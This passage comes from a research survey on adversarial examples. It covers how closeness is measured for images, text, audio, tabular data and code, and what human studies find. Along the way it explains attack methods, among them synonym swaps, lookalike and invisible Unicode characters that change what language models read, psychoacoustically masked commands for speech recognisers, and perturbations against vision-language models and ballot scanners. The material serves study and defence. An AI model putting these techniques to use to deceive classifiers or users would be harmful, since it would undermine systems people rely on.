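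The people who saw the edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw clean ones, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale compared with 4.47, so they evidently saw a different digit. Confidence in the altered photographs fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become unclear instead of turning into something else. The changes allowed to the photographs were also large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits, but point out that a search for adversarial examples might also fail there.

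### Networks that ignore a change of digit

If a small change can alter what a picture shows, a network that ignores every small change will sometimes be wrong. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks fail to react to many changes that matter for the task, in addition to their familiar fault of reacting to changes that don't. On MNIST and ImageNet, the researchers could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the numbers that the network's inner layers computed. They blamed this partly on cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

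Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same fault within a fixed budget. Write f for the network's label and O for the label that people give. Starting from an image x that the network gets right, they call x* an invariance-based adversarial example if

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x)

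People must also agree that x* shows some class, so a smudge does not count.

They used MNIST. According to an earlier paper on the problem, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), it was then the only dataset on which researchers considered robustness within a norm nearly solved. For each test digit, they searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, and they could rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it and resize it. In the L∞ version, they changed each pixel's value in the test digit towards the match as far as the limit allowed. In the L0 version, they grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and tried changing only some of the clusters. In one case, changing a single cluster turned an 8 into a 3.

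Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing a median of 25 pixels. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21 percent of digits and hand editing on 26 percent. With a limit of 0.4, those rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. L∞ distance ordered Goodfellow's examples correctly, but even a limit of 0.3 allows changes that make people read a different digit.

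An ordinary network gave the new label to 33 percent of the 21 digits that the automatic attack had changed by at most 0.3. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of that size gave it to none. The sample is small, but all the robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one on the 37 digits changed by at most 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, the networks trained on larger changes agreed with people less often.

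Even a proof of robustness does not solve this problem. A defence published in 2019 came with a proof that, for 87 percent of the MNIST test digits, no L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change the network's output from the original label. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, which is the wrong behaviour when the digit has changed.

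Goodfellow's L2 figures show why changing the perturbation budget cannot solve this. Suppose a 9 is 2.83 away from a 4, and a noisy version of the same 4 is 4.8 away. A network that gives one answer everywhere within 4.8 of the clean 4 will call the 9 a 4. If it gives one answer only within 2.8, it gets the 9 right but may still fail on the noisy 4. Tramèr and colleagues show that this tradeoff arises whenever the distance measure places an image closer to one from another class than to one from its own. The tradeoff comes from training the network to give the same answer within a fixed radius. A network that had learned what makes a 4 could label all three images correctly.

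Ordinary testing misses the problem because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, unlike the altered ones. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8. It still does so after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A network can rely on such a feature and score well on both clean and perturbed test digits. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

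### Photographs at the usual budget

The same problem arises with photographs of small objects, because covering the object changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture using an L2 perturbation of 19. The goldfinch is still visible after adding random noise of the same L2 size. They also cite earlier work that turned CIFAR-10 pictures of one class into another with L∞ perturbations of 32/255, a size that some defences had tried to withstand.

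In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether pictures keep their class even within the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, which is only 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, a record at the time. AutoAttack, the standard set of searches, therefore fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

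Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, the researchers assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, which gives an average of 90.46 percent. They reached a similar figure separately by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of artificial images, then fitting curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90 percent, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. The researchers infer that this is roughly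 the benchmark's ceiling under current scoring. Reaching it with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading graphics processors.

Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, so most of its failures are real. The estimate of human accuracy is also rough, because it comes from only three people, all from the research team. They labelled about 64 percent of the attacked images correctly and did only about 25 points better on the clean versions. This means they misread roughly a tenth of these small pictures even without perturbation, so some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start. The 90 percent figure isn't a strict limit on human accuracy either, because the search was designed to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse on images chosen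 to fool them.

### The right label on an unreadable picture

Borji's main experiment, from July 2026, reverses the usual search. It looks for a picture x′ that is at least a set distance from the clean image x and still gets the correct label y:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

At each step, the search changes the picture to lower the loss for the correct label. If the picture is still too close to the original, the search moves it to the required distance. CIFAR-10 networks gave every picture the correct label, with nearly 100 percent confidence, out to an L2 distance of about 16. At that distance, the pictures look like coloured noise.

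Borji's five participants labelled 85 percent of the clean pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell to 63 percent at a distance of 5, 37 percent at 8 and 8 percent at 16, where they mostly answered that they could not tell. The study collected only 146 judgements of these pictures and their clean originals, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall is too large to be due to chance. An adversarially trained network with 45 percent robust accuracy under ordinary attacks kept its label just as reliably, so the training did not help.

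A second network, which the search had not used, still labelled 48.5 percent of the most distant pictures correctly, compared with 14.5 percent of pictures moved the same distance by random noise. People found both kinds about equally hard to recognize at that distance. A test that keeps the clean image's label scores the first network as 100 percent accurate on pictures that hardly anyone can recognize.

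### Distances modelled on human judgement

Since pixel norms fit human judgement so poorly, some researchers replace them with measures designed to match it. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images one small patch at a time:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patch's average brightness in the two images, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much its pixels vary in each. The covariance, σ₁₂, measures whether light and dark fall in the same places, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over its patches. Brightening a patch evenly changes only the brightness terms, while scrambling its pixels lowers the covariance.

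SSIM still depends on the images being aligned. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between the horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy. SSIM can also be high for pictures of different things. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face, but only 0.87 against a copy of itself with random noise.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is a 2018 measure that compares what a trained network computes from the two images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, write it as

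D(x, x′) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,ᵥ ‖ωₗ ⊙ (θₗₕᵥ − θ′ₗₕᵥ)‖²

LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs. Each convolutional layer l produces a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions. At each position, a list of numbers records how strongly each of the layer's features is present there. After rescaling, the list at row h and column v is θ for one image and θ′ for the other. LPIPS subtracts one list from the other, multiplies the difference in each feature by a weight from ω, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over the positions in each layer and adds the averages for all the layers.

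The weights are trained so that LPIPS matches human choices. People compared an original picture patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked more similar. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) measured how often LPIPS agrees with people. Guessing would give 50 percent, and even a perfect measure would fall short of 100 percent because people do not always agree with each other.

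| Source of the distortion | Agreement with people | Agreement after one copy is perturbed by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 83.5% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary image processing | 74.6% | 64.4% |
| Enlarging a small picture | 71.4% | 58.5% |
| Adding colour | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Generating in-between video frames | 63.0% | 52.6% |
| Removing blur | 60.9% | 51.7% |

The last column shows that LPIPS has adversarial examples of its own. LPIPS computes distance from a network's inner layers, so an attacker can follow the gradient of that distance as easily as the gradient of a label. Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for perturbations that make the distance as large as possible within an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. For nearly all the ImageNet pictures they tested, LPIPS rose above 0.5, the level at which, according to earlier work, people can see a difference, yet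 they describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

They then trained the weights on perturbed pictures to make a version called R-LPIPS. It agreed with people about as often as LPIPS on most kinds of distortion and was harder to fool. They also used it to limit attacks on two networks trained to withstand changes that LPIPS rates as small. The networks were 2.1 and 9.8 percent accurate under the strongest attack limited by LPIPS, but 0 and 0.2 percent accurate under the same attack limited by R-LPIPS. Part of this drop may be because R-LPIPS tends to give lower values, so the same limit of 0.5 can allow larger changes.

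LPIPS can also assign a small distance to large pixel changes. Wang and colleagues replaced the L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's search with LPIPS, and the resulting perturbations were much larger in pixel terms and often resembled changes in lighting or contrast. Wang and colleagues call them imperceptible, but Fazlija and colleagues warn that automatic measures predict human perception poorly and recommend testing such attacks with human participants.

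### Why a perfect measure would already be a classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot remove this difficulty entirely. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance for handwritten digits, a simple classifier could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new picture the label of the nearest example. It would never make a mistake, because the nearest example would always be from the picture's own class.

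Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. Building a perfect measure of meaning is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and anyone who had the measure would no longer need to test classifiers with it.

This rules out a distance that ranks every pair of images correctly, but a test only needs a region around each clean image in which the label holds. The region can leave out many other images with the same content. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level almost certainly preserves the label. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the 10,000 attacked test images were invalid. A good score within a small region doesn't show how well a model handles rotated or recoloured pictures.

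Another option is to ask people which images look alike. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) built a search that proposes up to 20 altered images at a time. A person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the search generates the next batch from those. The method needs no numerical distance, and people are better at choosing between pictures than at rating similarity with a number. Different people made similar choices, and the method found mistakes even in networks trained to withstand L∞ perturbations. Each mistake took about ten questions to find, so the method is slow for large tests.

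## How is closeness judged for text, sound and software?

A pixel can change invisibly, by one grey level in 256, but text has no edit that small. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and a reader can usually see it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ask what an adversarial example in text could be if a change to the words is never invisible.

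A single edit can also change a text's correct label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that adding "not" can reverse the sentiment of a review. If attacks didn't have to preserve the correct label, an attacker could simply replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim success when the classifier rightly changed its answer.

The gradient searches used on images don't work directly on text either. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and a search can move that vector along the slope of the loss. But the new vector almost never matches a real word, so the attack has to substitute the word with the nearest vector. Xu and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind, which mostly produced incoherent strings of words.

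### Substitutes for a small step

Morris and colleagues sort the limits researchers use instead into four kinds. An attack may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters or avoid looking altered. Which limits matter depends on the attacker's situation, and Gilmer and colleagues describe five such situations.

Edit distance is the easiest to compute. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe a score based on it:

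character score = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

Morris and colleagues use "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning but replaces only 4 of the 39 characters, so the similarity score is about 0.90. Starting the line with "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and takes about ten edits. Edit distance is more useful for typing errors, which readers can correct as they read.

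Synonym swaps aim to preserve meaning directly. An attack can take replacements from a thesaurus, from a language model's guesses at a missing word, or from words with similar vectors. It measures the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, allows the same comparison between sentences. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, requires a cosine of at least 0.5 (60 degrees) between a word and its replacement, and at least about 0.88 (29 degrees) between the original and altered sentences.

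One of the film reviews that Morris and colleagues print says that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler made three swaps:

- "riveting" became "baffling"
- "romantic" became "sappy"
- "ride" became "motorbike"

The result, "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", passed both thresholds. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled the original positive and the new version negative. This counted as a successful attack, but most readers would probably call the new sentence negative too, if they could make sense of it. A swap can go wrong even when the words are related, as it did here when "motorbike" replaced "ride", because the reviewer meant a different kind of ride.

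Other swaps expose real mistakes. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's answer from negative to positive.

Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool catch some bad swaps. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples. But people and checkers disagree about grammar. In Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy's *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people reported errors in 38.9 percent of altered texts, while LanguageTool found them in only 17.7 percent. As attacks changed more words, the checker found more errors but people reported fewer.

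### When the similarity check is wrong

The sentence encoder that judged the motorbike review is itself a neural network, so it can make mistakes too. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that researchers had been blaming all such cases on the model under attack. Write F for that model, S for the similarity model and ε for the similarity threshold. An attack on a text x then succeeds if it finds a text x′ with

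F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

A search can satisfy these conditions by finding an error in either F or S. Morris calls x′ a second-order adversarial example if it fools S, whether or not it also fools F.

One example comes from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly said that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The altered version was "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly called it a contradiction. The sentence encoder still rated the two versions as similar, so the usual scoring would count the model's correct answer as a failure. (Learned measures of image similarity have the same weakness.)

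To see how often this happens, Morris ran two attacks at a range of thresholds. One swapped in synonyms to fool each of nine classifiers. The other targeted the similarity model itself, replacing at least three words with their opposites while trying to keep the similarity score high. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, and Morris takes this as a sign that most published examples expose real errors in the model under attack.

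That inference is weak because the comparison shows how often two different searches succeed, not how many of the first search's results are valid. A thesaurus can supply a word with the wrong sense, so some of the synonym attack's successes may be second-order.

The choice of similarity model also matters. Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word. The encoder was the better check for all nine classifiers, even though BERTScore had done better on a test of deliberately difficult paraphrases. Fluency checks can fail too. Xu and colleagues tried a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, and it rated incoherent text from one attack as very acceptable.

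### What people say about altered texts

The papers that introduced these attacks reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported this for an attack based on a genetic algorithm. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reported it for TextFooler, using human ratings of 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" and 0 for "dissimilar". The average ratings were 0.91 and 0.86 on two datasets.

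Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question. They highlighted the changes and asked people how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results, since two long texts that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

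Morris later wrote that people in this study judged the meaning preserved "around 65% of the time", but the study reports average ratings and gives no such percentage. The figure may come from an average rating of 3.28 out of 5, which is 65.6 percent of the maximum.

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds at which people would agree, on average, that the meaning was the same. They chose 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using a different sentence encoder, and added a grammar check. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent. The word threshold made the most difference; without it, the attack succeeded on 53–87 percent of texts.

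Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that such strict thresholds also exclude many swaps that people accept. The 5 to 15 percent may therefore understate how often valid changes fool the model. They nevertheless estimate that only 1 to 4 percent of successful published attacks preserve the meaning. They showed people single swaps in context and counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7, or "somewhat agree". For TextFooler, 24 percent of swaps passed. If each swap independently has a chance q of being valid, the chance that all i swaps in a text are valid is qⁱ. With q = 0.24, that is 24 percent for one swap, 6 percent for two and 1 percent for three. They reached their estimate by averaging these chances over the number of words each attack changes.

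That standard is stricter than a sentiment test needs, because a review can still be positive after its meaning changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked 378 people to label texts from nine attacks. The participants gave the original label to 71.9 percent of the altered texts and 88.8 percent of the unaltered ones. The table combines these labels with the ratings from Hauser and colleagues for the four attacks that both groups tested.

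| Attack | Source of new words | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating of a swap (1–7) | Texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Similar word vectors | 0.878 | 3.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | Thesaurus | None | 2.70 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 0.2 | 2.55 | 71.1% |
| BAE | Language model | 0.936 | 1.85 | 55.4% |

BAE had the strictest sentence threshold and the worst results. People gave its texts the original label only slightly more often than if they had guessed between positive and negative. BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, and "bad" often fits where "good" was. People gave TextFooler's texts the original label nearly as often as they did for unaltered texts, though they seldom agreed that a swap preserved the meaning. So if the correct label is the standard, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are real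 errors by the classifier.

Changing a word can preserve a text's meaning but still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine this happening with a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English, when "why" is changed to "wherefore".

People suspected a computer had changed 60.3 percent of the altered texts, compared with 21.4 percent of the originals. One response is to have people check every example before using it in a test. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered texts for testing language models, kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and that label matched the original text's label. On three of its tasks, the full filtering process discarded an average of 86 to 96 percent of the machine-made candidates.

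### Different codes, same appearance

Text has one strict equivalent of an invisible change. Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on a screen, as with the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а". Other characters produce no visible mark. Swapping in a lookalike or adding an invisible character changes the sequence of numbers a model receives without changing what a reader sees.

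According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), Boucher and colleagues in 2022 classified these changes into look-alikes, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions. The paper also notes that several leading language models read some characters as ordinary text even though almost no font displays them.

Such changes work outside the laboratory only if phones and networks leave the hidden codes intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for text messages altered with look-alikes or invisible characters. The changes survived transmission, and the altered messages looked identical to the originals on Android phones and iPhones, so no similarity threshold is needed. Defenders can also counter these changes more simply than synonym swaps, by converting look-alikes to a standard form and removing invisible characters before the model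 processes the text.

### Sounds that hide other sounds

Audio is more like images than text is, because a recording is a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner made such changes to get a speech recogniser to transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose. They limited the largest change to any one number, but people could still hear the changes.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced this limit with a model of hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For each short stretch of a recording, they calculated a threshold θ(k) at each frequency k, below which the speech should hide any added sound. With p(k) as the loudness of the perturbation, the search minimised

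L(f(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

The first term is small when the recogniser f outputs the target sentence t. The second penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold, and α sets the balance between the two. The attack produced the target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) tested a more detailed masking model on a different recogniser. The table shows what listeners reported in both studies.

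| Study and response | Unaltered audio | Attack limited by a norm | Attack limited by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues: heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Qin and colleagues: called it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues: called it clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues: called it identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |

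Masking helped in both studies, but neither attack was completely inaudible. When Qin and colleagues played an original and its altered version together, listeners picked the original 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 80 percent in the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, which had only 25 listeners, all colleagues and friends of the researchers. Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked about noise differently, telling listeners to look for artifacts and manipulation, which may have made them more suspicious.

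Relative to the speech, the masked perturbations in the later study were an average of 15.7 decibels stronger than the ones limited by a norm, or about 37 times as powerful, yet listeners noticed them less. So physical size is a poor measure of closeness for sound too.

People understood the words even when they noticed the change. All 25 listeners transcribed their recording correctly, whichever attack had altered it. Three also heard something in the background, and one of them made out "please" from the hidden command "Please open the door". In an earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners recognised only the original words.

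A perturbation is harder to hide if it must still work when played through a loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues made adversarial audio clips that worked about half the time in simulated rooms, and listeners heard noise in 83 percent of the clips.

### Records that an expert might check

A loan application is a row of entries, such as income, age and number of pets. Few people can tell at a glance whether such a row deserves a loan or whether someone has altered it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore define a small change as one that an expert is unlikely to check. They give each entry j a weight vⱼ for its importance and measure a change r by

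d(r) = √(Σ (vⱼ rⱼ)²)

Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and number of pets a weight of 0.1, with both on comparable scales. Raising income by one unit then counts as a change of 0.9, while raising the number of pets by three counts as only 0.3. The altered entries must also stay within the range found in the data, so an age can't be negative.

On four credit datasets, this method changed the model's decision for 86 percent of applications in one set and about 95 percent in the others. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of a standard image attack before weighting, but smaller after it. No expert looked at the results. Ballet and colleagues weighted each entry by how strongly it correlated with the outcome and assumed that experts would focus on the strongly correlated ones. They also treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered applicant could have 2.4 pets. On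 one dataset, the weighted change is hard to call small, because it was about four times the distance to the nearest real applicant.

### Programs that do the same thing

For software, closeness means that the program still does the same job, and how its code looks may not matter at all. Renaming a variable can alter hundreds of characters without affecting what the program does, while changing "<" to "<=" adds one character and may give a different result. Biggio and colleagues relied on this idea in 2013 when they added keywords to malicious PDFs but removed none, because removing any could have broken the files.

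Two pieces of source code can also look the same but behave differently. Code containing look-alike, invisible or reordered characters looks familiar to a programmer, but a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, reads the underlying character codes and may reject the program or produce a different one. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested how well GPT models understand code containing such characters.

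Preserved function is a clearer standard than preserved meaning, because anyone can run the original and modified programs and compare the results. Matching results on a thousand inputs don't guarantee a match on the next one, though, and no general procedure can decide whether any two programs always behave alike. An attacker can avoid this problem by making only changes known not to affect the program's behavior, such as adding data that it never reads.

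## Can people see the perturbations, and are people affected by them?

Papers on adversarial images often call the perturbations imperceptible, but few of them test this on viewers. The word can stand for three separate claims:

- People cannot tell a perturbed image from a clean one.
- People notice the change but dismiss it as noise, and still recognise the object.
- The perturbation has no effect on what people report seeing.

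Whether people can see a perturbation and whether it affects their answers are separate questions. In experiments so far, people can detect perturbations at some commonly used size limits, but they usually still recognise the object. Their answers are also slightly biased towards the wrong label that the perturbation was designed to produce.

### Telling perturbed images from clean ones

People cannot see the smallest perturbations. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the change in images like the panda is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Finding out whether people can see larger perturbations takes an experiment.

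In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot perturbations meant to mislead vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They showed people 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each "perturbed" or "clean". The table gives averages over ten groups of participants.

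| Budget (L∞) | Perturbed images called perturbed | Clean images called perturbed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants judged 58 percent of the perturbed images at the larger budget, 16/255, to be clean, even though they knew to look for changes. But participants could see more than this suggests. Someone who was only guessing would call clean and perturbed images "perturbed" equally often. These participants gave that answer 21 times as often for perturbed images as for clean ones at 16/255, and four times as often at 8/255. They seem to have answered "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure.

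Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates caution from the ability to see a difference. It assumes that each image gives an impression of having been altered, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the perturbation shifts the curve. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. At 16/255 this gives −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85, and at 8/255 it gives −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88. On this model, a person shown one clean and one perturbed image, and told to pick the perturbed one, would be right about 90 percent of the time at the larger budget and 73 percent at the smaller. These are rough estimates, because they pool answers from different people and a false-alarm rate as low as 2 percent is hard to measure precisely. Still, neither budget is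 imperceptible to people who are looking for a change.

The same budget can produce perturbations that differ greatly in visibility. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. All the images were perturbed by up to 16/255, but participants were told that exactly half were and asked to pick those 20. They picked 84 percent of the images from one attack, 54 percent from another, and 30 and 32 percent from the other two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these figures only rank the attacks and don't measure how often people would notice each one. The L1 and L2 norms don't fully explain the ranking either, since the attack picked most often made slightly smaller changes, by both measures, than the one picked 54 percent of the time.

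Some researchers run a detection test only to choose a perturbation size that people are unlikely to notice. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used noise at ε = 5 because this level was below people's detection threshold in a pilot experiment. Such a threshold is usually a set score on a discrimination test, such as 75 percent correct, so people may still do better than chance when the noise is below it.

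### Noticing the change and ignoring it

Many attackers only need a change that doesn't arouse suspicion. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied the bubbles that US voters fill in on paper ballots. They wanted perturbations that would not make a voter think somebody had already filled in the bubble or tampered with the ballot. Six US election-security experts examined printed examples and chose the "imperceivable" level for each kind of perturbation by majority vote.

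For L∞, they chose 16/255 from six levels between 4/255 and 255/255. For L2, they allowed a norm of 2. They let an attack change only one of the 2,000 pixels in a bubble by any amount, or 20 pixels by up to 64/255. These limits are expert judgements about what would go unnoticed on a printed page. A vote among experts cannot measure how often an ordinary voter would notice the marks or suspect a clean ballot.

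Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked people to classify single perturbed photographs and found relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 grey levels. At 32 grey levels, with no time limit, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" were wrong 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. Most people still saw the right animal, but the perturbation had some effect, perhaps because it covered up useful parts of the picture.

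Photographs of this size contain more detail than people need to recognize what they show. But in the small CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, even perturbations within 8/255 made some of them stop showing their original class.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Nobody can compute a brain's gradients the way an attacker can compute a network's, so experiments on people test for transfer. Researchers build a perturbation to fool networks and then check whether it also affects human viewers.

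Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the perturbations as likely as possible to transfer to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once and kept only images that fooled all ten. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 grey levels, which people could see on the screen.

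The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose a label from a pair (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). The exposure was short so that people would sometimes err even on clean images, and a small effect could show up as a change in the error rate. It was also meant to leave the brain less time for feedback between its visual areas, which probably made its processing more like that of the networks, where signals travel only forwards.

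People might make more mistakes on perturbed pictures simply because the pictures are noisier. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues compared them with pictures that had the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps the amount of noise the same, but the pattern no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on at most 1.5 percent of images, while the upright version fooled them on 57 to 89 percent.

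People were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. Some participants did more than one of the three pairs, which gave 91 comparisons. Accuracy was lower for the upright version in 61 of them.

This could still mean that the upright perturbation was better at hiding the animal. Another condition addressed this possibility by making both answers wrong. For example, participants might see an airplane, perturbed by 40 grey levels towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding the airplane would not favour either answer, yet people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was clear in people's quicker answers but not significant in their slowest ones.

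The 2018 paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs. Veerabadran and colleagues report that errors rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the flipped version (a 95 percent confidence interval). Their first experiment uses the same 38 people, and they state that it originally appeared in the 2018 paper, so it should be counted as the same result rather than as a replication.

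### Two versions of the same picture

The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used new participants, removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. At these sizes, a person who sees an omelette will say "omelette" whatever the perturbation. The researchers therefore showed participants two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both show the same omelette, so the omelette gives no reason to prefer either.

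| Experiment | People | The two versions | Example question | Bias above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
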